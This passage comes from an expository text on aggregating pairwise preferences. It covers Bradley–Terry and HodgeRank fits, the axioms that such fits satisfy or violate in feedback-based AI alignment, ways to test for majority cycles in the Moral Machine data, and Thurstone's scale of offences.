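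The 3.84 threshold assumes that the answers are independent. If the same people judge all three pairs, they are not, and the researcher should calculate the threshold by resampling whole raters. The result also depends heavily on the sample size. Three majorities of 52 per cent in a cycle, with 100 answers per pair, give a $G^2$ of about 0.5, far below the threshold. With millions of answers, almost any model will fail the test.

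Failing the test also does not show that there is a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C and 90 per cent prefer B to C. The majorities form the ranking A, B, C, but with 100 answers on each pair $G^2$ is about 29. The Bradley–Terry model fails because it cannot make the majority for B over C so large while keeping the other two small.

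*HodgeRank* measures how much of the data a scale can account for. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, start from a number for each pair that says how strongly the voters prefer one option to the other. For votes, this can be the margin in percentage points. The method looks for scores $s$ whose differences come as close as possible to the margins $Y$, by minimising

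$$\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}\,\big(s_a - s_b - Y_{ab}\big)^2,$$

where $w_{ab}$ is the weight of the pair. The differences between the scores are the part of the data that fits a scale. What remains is purely circular: at each option, the weighted remainders add up to zero.

With equal weights and every pair compared, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. In the example, A's margins are +40 against B and −20 against C, so its score is 20/3, or about 6.7. B's score is 0 and C's is about −6.7.

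| Comparison | Margin | Scale part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +40 | +6.7 | +33.3 |
| B over C | +40 | +6.7 | +33.3 |
| C over A | +20 | −13.3 | +33.3 |

The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the margins, so we can calculate each part's share of the variation in the votes. In the first group, the squared margins total 3,600. The scale part supplies about 267 of this, or 7 per cent, and the circular part about 3,333, or 93 per cent. For the other 100 raters, with their three majorities of 55, the scores are the same but the scale part accounts for 89 per cent. If we use the logarithms of the odds instead of the margins, the circular share in the first group is still about 92 per cent.

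Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" and argue that a ranking published without one is incomplete. They also warn against treating the circular part as error, since it may be a real property of what the voters want. With more options, the method separates circles of three from longer circles that do not break up into threes, which can occur only when some pairs have no comparisons. They give the example of gourmets whose preferences form one circle over hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another over caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking then reliably places the second group above the first, but its order within each group is meaningless.

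The circular part can be large even when the majorities do not cycle. In the 60, 60 and 90 per cent example, which has no cycle, it makes up about 30 per cent of the variation. With three options, the majorities cycle only if the circular part is larger than the scale part on every pair where the two point in opposite directions.

The split also depends on the weights. In Jiang and colleagues' version, each voter who compares a pair adds one to its weight, so asking ten times as often about A and C again reverses the order of the scores. The circular share falls from 93 to 66 per cent, but the scale looks better only because the extra answers all concern the one pair that it now gets right. Weighting all pairs equally avoids this but relies more on the pairs with the fewest answers.

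### What the fit guarantees

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by which *axioms* it satisfies, where an axiom is a general property one might want any rule to have. Noothigattu and colleagues applied this approach to pooled pairwise comparisons and proved that maximum likelihood estimation satisfies two axioms for a large class of random utility models, including Bradley–Terry.

One property of the fit is *Pareto efficiency*. If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and also has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other option, then A's fitted utility is at least as high as B's. If B's were higher, swapping the two utilities would make the answers more probable, so the original utilities could not have been the best fit. A unanimous vote between A and B is not enough to guarantee this order. If it were, the three options in the example with 100 answers and two single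 ones would all need equal utilities.

The other property is *monotonicity*, which means that an extra answer in favor of A over B never lowers A or raises B relative to any other option. The proof is long because one answer can move every option on the scale. In one simulation with four options, extra answers about two of them reversed the order of the other two.

Even with monotonicity, raters can sometimes do better by answering dishonestly. In the 60, 60 and 90 per cent example, 60 raters rank the options A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 10 rank them C, B, A. A has 120 wins, B has 130 and C has 50, so B comes first. If 11 of the 60 claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 119 wins and A moves into first place, which is the result those 11 wanted. Each false answer lowers B and raises C, as monotonicity requires. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive has long been a known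 weakness of Borda voting.

### Overruled majorities without a cycle

Of the same 100 raters, 60 rank A first, so A beats both B and C by majority, yet its fitted utility is below B's. A also has the highest average in the utilities Siththaranjan and colleagues used to build the example, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. The fit favours B because 90 raters prefer B to C, and each of those preferences counts as much as a preference for B over A.

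*Pairwise majority consistency* requires that whenever the majority relation is a ranking, the output must be that ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood estimation violates it for every random utility model that meets mild conditions. In their counterexample, A beats B by 3 answers to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, with utilities of 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C. If B beat C by only 2 to 1 or 3 to 1, the fitted order would be A, B, C. B ties with A at 4 to 1 and leads from 5 to 1 upward.

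Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) observe in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this counterexample depends on unequal numbers of answers per pair. The problem can also arise with equal numbers, as in the 60, 60 and 90 per cent example. Noothigattu and colleagues also drew three vote shares at random, each between 50 and 100 per cent, so that the majorities always formed a ranking. Bradley–Terry got the ranking wrong in 16.6 per cent of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8 per cent. For Bradley–Terry with equal numbers of questions, the exact figure is one in six, which follows from the Borda result. Real vote shares are not uniformly random, so these percentages don't measure how often the models get the ranking wrong in practice.

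Noothigattu and colleagues do not regard the violation as a serious fault, because the model fits a strong preference on one pair at the expense of a weak majority on another, which they think may be a reasonable trade. Whether the trade is reasonable depends largely on what "strong" means. A vote of 90 to 10 shows that many raters agree, but they may all think the difference trivial. Anyone who defends the trade for moral questions has to explain why wide agreement that B is better than C should help B against A.

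The fourth property, *separability*, requires that if the fits to two data sets both put A above C, the fit to the combined data should too. In the counterexample, A beats C by 6 answers to 4 in each data set. The first also has 100 answers for C over B and one for B over C, and the second has 100 for B over A and one for A over B. Each data set puts A above C when fitted separately, but fitting them together under Thurstone–Mosteller gives A a utility of 0, B about 0.99 and C about 1.97. These utilities imply that only 2 per cent of raters prefer A to C, although 60 per cent did in both data sets.

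Neither data set has a majority cycle, but in the combined one A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. Pooling surveys that cover different pairs can create a cycle, and the fitted scale ranks the options without showing it. If both surveys include every pair equally often, this failure cannot happen under Bradley–Terry, because the fitted order is the order of total wins, and the wins from the two surveys add up. It can still happen under Thurstone–Mosteller. In simulations with three options and equal numbers of questions, Noothigattu and colleagues found it in about 1.5 per cent of pairs of data sets.

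Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement when majorities cycle. A method can satisfy it and still rank the members of a cycle in any order.

### When utility must be a weighted sum of features

The results so far let each option have whatever utility fits best. This is impractical with millions of possible scenarios, so researchers often compute utility as a weighted sum of an option's attributes and fit only the weights. This limits the possible rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues give the simplest case, in which three options have levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single attribute and a weighted sum can produce only two of their six rankings. In the example with 100 raters, the three attributes allow any utilities, so the fit is the same as before.

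Ge and colleagues prove that when the fitted scale must be a weighted sum of the options' attributes, Bradley–Terry and every similar method can violate even a unanimous preference. In their setting, each rater's preferences also follow a weighted sum of those attributes. They study language model training, where researchers fit a scale to people's choices between responses, but the theorem applies to any options with numerical attributes.

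The counterexample has two attributes and begins with three options, A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). Two thirds of the raters rank them A, B, C, and one third rank them C, B, A. Each pairwise majority is therefore two thirds, and the best-fitting utilities are about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A weight of 0.47 on the first attribute and 0 on the second produces exactly these utilities.

Next, we add a near copy of each option. The copies of A and B are slightly lower on the first attribute. The copy of C, C′, is lower by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ on the first attribute and higher by $\varepsilon/2$ on the second. If the larger group has weights (1, 4) and the smaller has (−1, 0), both score C′ higher than C by $\varepsilon$, so every rater prefers C′. The fitted weights stay close to (0.47, 0), so they rank C′ below C. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof has a wrong value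 for one set of weights, which is easy to correct. The weights (1, 4) give the ranking that the proof needs.)

The unanimous vote has so little effect because C and C′ are almost identical. With any moderate weights their scores are nearly equal, so the model gives each answer a probability of about one half, whichever option scores higher. The weights are determined by 12 of the 15 pairs among the six options. These 12 pairs compare options that are far apart, and the raters disagree about all of them.

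*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large weights make one side's answers very improbable, so the best fit keeps the weights small and puts them where they improve the fit most. Pairs that come up often, or whose options differ greatly, have more influence on this allocation.

Ge and colleagues show that penalizing each overruled majority, regardless of its size, restores majority consistency. But they also prove that any rule that uses only the direction of each majority, and not the vote counts, must sometimes violate a unanimous preference if its output has to be a weighted sum. They then construct a rule that is majority consistent and never violates a unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option that wins the most majority contests among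 those that the attributes and the unanimous preferences allow. In a cycle of three, each option wins one contest, so the rule has to break a tie.

### Richer formulas and better-chosen questions

The problem comes from a restriction on the utilities, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible formula does not remove it. For polynomials of any fixed degree $d$, they construct a set of $d(d+1)+2$ options on which Bradley–Terry reverses a unanimous preference. Their construction uses 4 options for a weighted sum, 8 for a quadratic and 32 for a polynomial of degree five. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters.

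The polynomial construction uses quite ordinary raters, two thirds of whom care only about the first attribute and one third only about the second. Majorities cannot cycle with two attributes and no negative weights, so cycles do not cause the failure. A sufficiently flexible formula avoids the problem for any particular list of options. But a formula flexible enough to give each option its own utility helps little in judging a scenario that nobody has compared, which was the reason for having a formula.

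Changing which comparisons raters are asked to make works better. The difference between the two options in a comparison is a vector in the space of attributes, with a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitted weights never contradict a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover every direction equally, all have the same length, and at least two raters have weights pointing in different directions.

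For Bradley–Terry there is a short way to see this. Let $v_i$ be rater $i$'s weights, scaled to length one, and $w$ the fitted weights. A rater who prefers the difference $x$ contributes $\log \sigma(w \cdot x)$ to the log-likelihood, and

$$\log \sigma(t) = \frac{t}{2} - \log\!\big(2\cosh(t/2)\big).$$

The second term is the same for $t$ and $-t$, so it doesn't depend on which option the rater chose. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of $w$. The first term is half of $w \cdot x$, and by symmetry the average of all the differences that rater $i$ prefers points along $v_i$. The best $w$ therefore points along $\sum_i v_i$, which has the same direction as the average of the raters' scaled weights. If every rater gives $x$ a positive score, so does the average.

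For the 100 raters, this average equals their mean weights, so the order is again A, B, C. The order no longer depends on how often anyone asked about A and C, because the design fixes the frequencies in advance.

Even with these ideal data, the fit can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters care only about the first attribute and 40 per cent only about the second, so the fitted weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. If one option is one unit better than another on the first attribute and two units worse on the second, 60 per cent of raters prefer it, but the fit ranks it lower. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Under majority consistency, the first group would decide every comparison where the groups disagree if it made up 51 per cent of raters, and none if it made up 49 per cent. In many applications, a compromise between the two groups seems preferable.

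Moral surveys could meet these conditions only roughly. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Bradley–Terry can again reverse a unanimous preference when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary from one direction to another. A researcher can rescale the lengths during fitting, but this doesn't change the directions. The options in an accident scenario differ by whole numbers of people and by attributes with only two or three levels, such as crossing legally or illegally, which leaves many directions with no pair of outcomes to represent them.

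## The Moral Machine data: what was asked and whether cycles can be seen

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. Awad and colleagues built it as a game whose results visitors could share, rather than drawing a sample in the usual way. It spread to 233 countries, dependencies and territories, where about 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions, an average of roughly 17 each.

The raters therefore selected themselves. About 70 per cent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample is not representative, but argue that it resembles the people most likely to buy self-driving cars first. When they reweighted the American answers to match census figures, the direction and order of the main effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. A cycle could be more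 sensitive to who took part, because it can depend on one narrow majority.

### How the website generated its questions

In every question, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills another. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a male or female executive, athlete or doctor, a dog, and a cat.

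A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve were themed, two each on species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of characters. In an age dilemma, for example, the program might set two boys against two elderly men. The thirteenth was random and could have any mix of characters on either side. In every dilemma, the program also varied three other attributes, for a total of nine: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

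The themed dilemmas left out some of the trade-offs most likely to produce a cycle. The example with 100 raters has a cycle because its options trade lives against youth and lawfulness. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas about number, the larger group always contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus extras. In the other themed dilemmas, the two groups were the same size. A choice between one child and three elderly people could therefore come up only in the random dilemma.

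### What the published effects measure

Awad and colleagues reported their results as *average marginal component effects*, a standard measure for experiments that vary many attributes at once. The effect of an attribute is the rate at which raters spare groups at one level minus the rate at which they spare groups at the other, averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose raters see 1,000 dilemmas between a younger and an older group and spare the younger one in 745. They spare the older group in the other 255, so the effect of youth is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49.

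Awad and colleagues found this effect for age. Of the nine preferences, the strongest was for humans over pets, followed by those for more characters, the young, lawful pedestrians, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians over passengers, and inaction. The effect of inaction was only 0.06, which means raters let the car stay on course in about 53 per cent of decisions.

The researchers also calculated an effect for each type of character. Raters were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. These figures come from random dilemmas in which the character was alone on its side, facing whatever group the program put on the other. They don't come from direct contests that pitted a girl or a cat against an adult.

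Such effects cannot show a cycle because they give each character a single number, the difference between its Borda score and the baseline's. In the example with 100 raters, the Borda scores are 55 per cent for A, 50 for B and 45 for C. With B as the baseline, the effect is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for C, which ranks A above C even though 60 raters prefer C to A.

The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the program generates. At first, every gender dilemma set women against men, and every species dilemma set humans against pets. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas between groups of the same kind, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase those of law, inaction and position in the car. The finding that age matters more than law is therefore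 partly a result of the choice of dilemmas.

### When the average effect contradicts the majority

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that an average marginal component effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is consistent. The effect combines how many people prefer a feature with how often that feature decides their choices, so a minority with a strong preference can outweigh a majority with a weak one.

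Suppose 100 raters choose whether to spare a younger or an older group of pedestrians. Sixty of them spare the group that is crossing legally, or the younger group if there is no legal difference. The other 40 always spare the older group. In half of the dilemmas, there is no legal difference between the groups. In the other half, only one group is crossing legally, and it is equally likely to be the younger or the older one.

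| Legal situation | Share of dilemmas | 60 raters spare | 40 raters spare | Younger group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1/2 | younger | older | 60% |
| Only the younger group is legal | 1/4 | younger | older | 60% |
| Only the older group is legal | 1/4 | older | older | 0% |

The younger group's average share is 45 per cent, so the effect of youth is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Yet when everything else is equal, 60 per cent of raters prefer to spare the young. The sign also depends on the mix of dilemmas, and is negative only if the older group alone is crossing legally in more than a sixth of them.

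Abramson and colleagues also worked out how to bound the proportion of respondents who prefer a feature. A simple version applies to the Moral Machine. Because the program varies the other attributes at random, they favour the younger group as often as the older one. A rater who prefers the older group when all else is equal will therefore spare the younger one in at most half of the dilemmas. A rater who prefers the younger group may spare it every time. If a share $f$ of raters prefer the younger group, its overall share of decisions is at most

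$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}.$$

The observed share is 0.745, so $f$ must be at least 0.49. This assumes that raters are consistent, weigh age separately from the other attributes, and all answer the same number of questions.

The large age effect makes it likely, but does not quite prove, that most raters prefer to spare the young. If raters with that preference were a minority, almost all of them would have to spare the younger group every time, and nearly everyone else would have to favour the old so slightly that some other attribute always determined their choice, which is hard to believe. The inaction effect is much weaker evidence of a majority preference. An effect of 0.06 implies only that at least 6 per cent of raters prefer inaction when all else is equal, and it is compatible with all of them doing so.

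Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023). Hainmueller and two of the other authors had introduced the measure. They agree that it combines the direction and intensity of preferences, and describe it as a generalised Borda rule. They think studying elections requires this, because real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. The average number of votes a candidate gains by being a woman may therefore matter more than whether most voters would prefer a woman to an otherwise identical man.

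Real accidents also differ in many respects, so part of this reply applies to them too. But an average over contexts is a good guide only if the contexts are realistic. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of legal situations does not match reality, and they reweighted the answers so that each legal situation counted equally. Doing the same in the table lowers the younger group's share to 40 per cent and the effect to −0.20. Also, a car faces one dilemma at a time, whereas a candidate faces the whole electorate once, so a policymaker who wants the car to do what most people would choose needs to know the majority in that dilemma.

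### Why cycles are hard to see in the raw answers

Seeing a majority cycle directly requires enough answers on each of three pairs. The rules for generating dilemmas allow about 26 million themed dilemmas, and raters made about 37 million decisions on them. These decisions are spread very unevenly across dilemmas, because each theme received about 6.1 million but some themes have far more possible dilemmas than others.

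| Theme | Possible dilemmas | Average decisions per dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 21.0 million | 0.3 |
| Species | 3.5 million | 1.8 |
| Social status | 1.1 million | 5.8 |
| Gender | 14,238 | 430 |
| Age | 8,298 | 730 |
| Fitness | 8,298 | 730 |

Age and fitness dilemmas recur often enough to measure majorities, and they include sets of three, such as a boy, a man and an elderly man. But these sets are among the least likely to produce a cycle. If raters' preferences over age are single-peaked, the majorities cannot cycle. Some raters might break this condition by putting the adult last, because children and the elderly are both vulnerable, but a cycle would need many such raters.

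No rater answers enough questions to show whether their own choices cycle. Someone who completes one session sees only one random dilemma, so they cannot judge all three pairs in a set that only random dilemmas cover. If the majorities did cycle, it would be hard to tell whether consistent raters disagreed with each other or individual raters answered in circles. We also cannot measure how often raters would change their minds, because Awad and colleagues consider it extremely improbable that anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

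Different people answer different pairs, but this is a smaller problem here than in many surveys because the program assigned dilemmas at random. If raters are consistent, the three shares should still sum to at most 2, apart from sampling error.

### A test that the public data allow

No one seems to have published a count of majority cycles in the Moral Machine's answers. A limited count is feasible because Awad and colleagues released the individual decisions with anonymous identifiers. The simplest version would use only dilemmas with one character on each side. The 20 character types make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. For each pair, a researcher would calculate the share of raters who spared each character, then look for sets of three whose majorities form a cycle.

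The number of answers per pair varies greatly. The themes include 79 of the 190 pairs, such as a dog against a doctor or a homeless person against an executive. If the program gives each group size an equal chance, each of these pairs would get between about 34,000 and 200,000 answers. The other 111 pairs, such as a girl against an athlete, occur only in random dilemmas. If the program chooses the size of each random group in the same way, one in 25 random dilemmas has a single character on each side, which leaves about 600 answers per pair. This estimate is consistent with the roughly one million observations that Awad and colleagues used to calculate the effects for single characters.

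Chance can produce cycles when contests are close. If the three pairs in a set of three are truly tied, their majorities will cycle a quarter of the time by chance alone, and there are 1,140 sets of three to check. One safeguard is to set the threshold for accepting a majority high enough that the chance of any mistake among the 190 pairs is at most 5 per cent. With 34,000 answers per pair, the threshold is about 51 per cent. With 600, it is about 57.5 per cent. Any cycle among the accepted majorities would then be unlikely to result from sampling error. As with the goodness-of-fit test, the calculation should resample whole raters.

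Only 125 of the 1,140 sets consist entirely of themed pairs, and 86 of those include a dog or a cat. Pets probably appear in few cycles because raters consistently spared humans, although the dog had a higher average effect than the criminal. The remaining 39 sets contain only humans, for example a homeless person, a man and a male doctor. Each of the other 1,015 sets has at least one pair with only about 600 answers, so the test would detect cycles there only if the majorities were fairly wide.

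A second check would also cover the narrow majorities. The researcher could fit a Bradley–Terry scale to the 190 contests, use it to simulate many data sets with the same number of answers on each pair, and count the apparent cycles in each. If the real data had many more cycles than the simulations, a single scale plus sampling error would not explain them.

The contests also pool 18 combinations of legal status, position in the car and effect of inaction. A cycle in the pooled shares might therefore come from averaging over these situations. Limiting the test to two pedestrians at a crossing without signals would avoid most of this averaging, but could leave only about 100 answers or fewer on the less common pairs.

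Even a clear finding of no cycles would not rule out cycles that involve the number of lives, the attribute that mattered most among human characters, because the test compares only single characters. Detecting those cycles would require comparing groups from the random dilemmas, and almost none of those pairs recur often enough to test.

### Two reanalyses from 2026

Two recent papers use the Moral Machine data to simulate collective decisions. Both first replace the answers with fitted models, and neither reports a count of cycles.

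Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, treat 137 countries as voters. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to each country's answers, which gives each country weights on 24 moral features. They leave out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and countries whose model correctly predicts less than half of its own training answers. They then simulate 60 elections, each with 100 "policies" as options instead of accidents. Each policy is a random list of 24 numbers, and a country's utility for a policy is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the country's corresponding weight.

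The paper is about which options a society should regard as acceptable, so each country also approves some of the policies. In half of the elections, a country approves the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies it likes best. In the other half, it approves the policies that match its view on more than half of the dilemmas where it has a strong opinion.

Dong and colleagues test an adapted version of the *Smith set*, among other methods. The ordinary Smith set contains every option that can reach all the others through a chain of majority wins or ties. It contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all the top options if they form a cycle. Without ties, a set of more than one option therefore reveals a cycle. In the adapted version, a country counts in favour of one policy over another if it approves only the first, or if it approves neither and prefers the first. A country that approves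 both does not count for either.

This change prevents the method from detecting cycles in these elections. Dong and colleagues prove that if at least one option has every voter's approval, the adapted Smith set consists of exactly the options that all voters approve. All 60 Moral Machine elections had such an option. The countries' majority preferences might still form a cycle over the unanimously approved options, but the method doesn't use preferences between them.

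In some of the elections, each country approved only 20 of the 100 policies, yet at least one policy was approved by all 137 countries. Their fitted weights must therefore be quite similar, which makes wide majority cycles among the countries less likely. Such cycles would be easy to check for, since the 137 lists of weights determine the majority between any two policies.

However, fitting a model to each country's answers can remove a cycle that exists in the raw data. Suppose that the raters in every country were split 40:30:30, as in the example, and answered equally often about each pair. All 137 countries' Bradley–Terry models would rank the options A, B, C, placing A above C even though 60 per cent of the raters in every country prefer C to A.

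Country models can also form a cycle when the raters themselves do not. If three countries' models rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, they form a cycle, with each majority two votes to one. But if everyone in the first country holds its ranking and that country has more than half of the raters, there is no cycle among the raters. Country samples do differ greatly in size, ranging from 101 to 448,125 respondents in Awad and colleagues' analysis of 130 countries.

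Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fit a separate model to each rater instead. This preserves differences between raters in the same country, but requires raters who answered far more questions than most. They keep people with 100 to 500 "responses", although their table gives an average of 69 comparisons per rater. A "response" may be a row of data, since Awad and colleagues recorded each dilemma's two outcomes as separate observations. Even 69 comparisons would take more than five sessions, and these raters would have seen a summary of their own choices after each session.

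The individual models predict poorly. In a random sample of 200 raters, they correctly predicted 60.1 per cent of answers not used to fit them. Adding squared terms reduced this to 58.6 per cent, and adding interactions between features reduced it to 58.1 per cent. The simplest model's average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005. A model that gave every answer a probability of one half would have scored 0.69, and lower is better. One reason may be that the 20 features are the character types and omit the crossing signals, so a rater who always spares lawful pedestrians would appear to answer almost at random.

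Wojtowicz and colleagues report an average majority margin of 0.41 for the Moral Machine and 0.66 for kidney allocation. If the margin is the winning share minus the losing share, 0.41 corresponds to a vote of about 70 to 30. This does not rule out cycles, since the example with 100 raters contains one with margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The reported margin is also based on predicted votes, so it depends on the quality of the models.

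The paper estimates how much including each rater's data changes the outcome for every other rater, and repeats the estimate with two random halves of each person's answers. For the Moral Machine, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.08, which gives some idea of how noisy these models are. Counting majority cycles among such models would probably undercount them, because random errors in the weights make the spread of opinion look more symmetrical than it is, and a symmetrical spread cannot produce a cycle.

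## Experiments in which the same people compare every pair

The Moral Machine's raters each answered too few questions to show whether their own choices formed a cycle. In a *complete design*, every rater judges every pair of options, so a researcher can look for cycles in each rater's answers as well as in the majority choices.

Without this, two very different groups can look the same. Here are two groups of 100 raters:

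| Answers | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rank A, B, C | 45 | 45 |
| Rank B, C, A | 20 | 0 |
| Rank C, A, B | 20 | 0 |
| Rank C, B, A | 15 | 35 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 20 |
| **Votes for A over B** | **65** | **65** |
| **Votes for B over C** | **65** | **65** |
| **Votes for C over A** | **55** | **55** |

Both groups have the same majority cycle. In the first, every rater is consistent, and the cycle comes from disagreement between them. In the second, the 80 consistent raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C by 45 to 35 each time, so they have no cycle on their own. The cycle appears when the 20 raters who answered in a circle are included.

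Neither the pooled totals nor a scale fitted to them can show whether a majority cycle comes from disagreement among consistent raters or from raters who answered in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When every rater compares every pair, the researcher can leave out those who answered in a circle and count again. With many options, almost everyone may have a circle somewhere, so it makes more sense to do this separately for each set of three.

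The drawback is the number of questions. Eight options make 28 pairs, but 19 options make 171.

### Counting circular triads

A *circular triad* is a set of three options on which one rater's answers form a cycle. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a rater's consistency by counting the rater's circular triads.

The count needs only the number of contests that each option won. If a rater's answers on three options form a ranking, one option beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An option with $a_i$ wins beats both of the others in $a_i(a_i-1)/2$ sets of three, so the number of circular triads among $n$ options is

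$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2}.$$

The largest possible value, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-4)/24$ if $n$ is even and $n(n^2-1)/24$ if it is odd. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistence* is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

which is 1 for a rater with no circular triads and 0 for a rater with as many as possible.

Their own example, reproduced in the University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, is a dog choosing between six foods. The dog chose meat and chocolate four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. Six foods make 20 sets of three, and the sum in the formula is 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15, which leaves five circular triads. The maximum is eight, so the coefficient is 0.375. Tossing a coin for every pair would also give five circular triads on average.

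The dog was more orderly than this suggests, because four of its five circular triads involve the same answer, its choice of apple over meat. Reversing that answer leaves only the circle of biscuit, pear and cheese and raises the coefficient to 0.875. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only reasons of simplicity and convenience for counting triads. An alternative measure is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to produce a ranking, which for the dog is two out of 15.

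The same formula works for the majority relation if $a_i$ is the number of majority contests that option $i$ wins. In the 40:30:30 example, the majority relation has a coefficient of 0 even though every rater has a coefficient of 1. A high average coefficient across raters is therefore no evidence against a majority cycle.

A rater's circular triad can also come from a guess or a change of mind, and one answer per pair cannot show which.

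### Thurstone's scale of offences

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone built an early moral scale from a complete design. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery, adultery and homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and, if the two seemed equal, had to guess. Everyone received a sheet of definitions because some students in preliminary trials had not known all the terms. No pair had more than five missing answers.

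For each pair, Thurstone converted the share of students who thought one offence worse into a distance using the normal curve, as in the Thurstone–Mosteller model. He then averaged each offence's distances from all the others and set vagrancy, the least serious, to zero.

The resulting scale placed all four sex offences above every property offence. It ranked rape first and homicide second, although 56 per cent of the students thought homicide was worse when they compared the two directly.

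Thurstone noticed the reversal and suggested that unreliable data might explain it. This is possible, because an evenly split population would produce a majority at least this large, in either direction, in about one in 20 samples of 266 students. However, his method could also cause the reversal with perfectly reliable data. When an offence is compared with vagrancy, the distance for that pair is 1.64 if 95 per cent of students think the offence worse, and 2.33 if 99 per cent do. About 11 students account for this increase of 0.69, which is more than twice the 0.30 that homicide gains over rape from their direct comparison. A few unusual opinions about vagrancy could therefore decide which offence comes first.

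The reversal does not imply a cycle. A cycle through this pair would require majorities of students to judge some third offence less serious than rape but more serious than homicide, which seems unlikely when homicide is second on the scale.

The accuracy of the scale also limits how large the smallest majority in any other cycle could be. Thurstone compared the observed shares with those his scale predicted, after estimating a separate amount of noise for each offence. Some differed by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. Every majority cycle includes at least one majority for which the scale predicts a share of 50 per cent or less. If no prediction was wrong by more than nine points, that majority cannot have been larger than 59 per cent.

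Thurstone tested only the pooled shares, so none of this shows how consistent the individual students were. Nineteen offences make 969 sets of three, and one student's choices could be circular in up to 285 of them.

His model described one observer who judges the same pairs many times, with impressions that vary from one occasion to the next, but his data came from 266 people who each judged the pairs once. He called this "a weak point in the argument". To get around it, he assumed that extreme opinions about an offence were less common than opinions near the group's average. His main defence was that the scale's predictions were good. For example, it implied that 83 per cent would think seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did.

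### Later studies of offences

Even when a scale predicts the pooled shares well, the individual raters may not agree on it. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students judge all pairs of 10 offences. The pooled answers fitted a Thurstone scale very well, and that scale resembled both Thurstone's own and one that Clyde Coombs published in 1967.

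The scale did not fit every student. Borg found subgroups who divided the offences into sets that were incomparable in seriousness, and 69 per cent of the averaged data combined answers from such subgroups. He concluded that the scale described a regularity of the population. This supports Thurstone's worry about his own argument, since someone who finds two kinds of offence incomparable is not just judging their relative seriousness imprecisely.

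Other repetitions have focused more on whether the order of offences lasts. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) gave the original pairs and definitions to 260 college students. Vagrancy still ranked last, but homicide now ranked first, as it did in a 1966 data set that Stone lists. The students judged bootlegging and seduction less serious than raters had in 1927.

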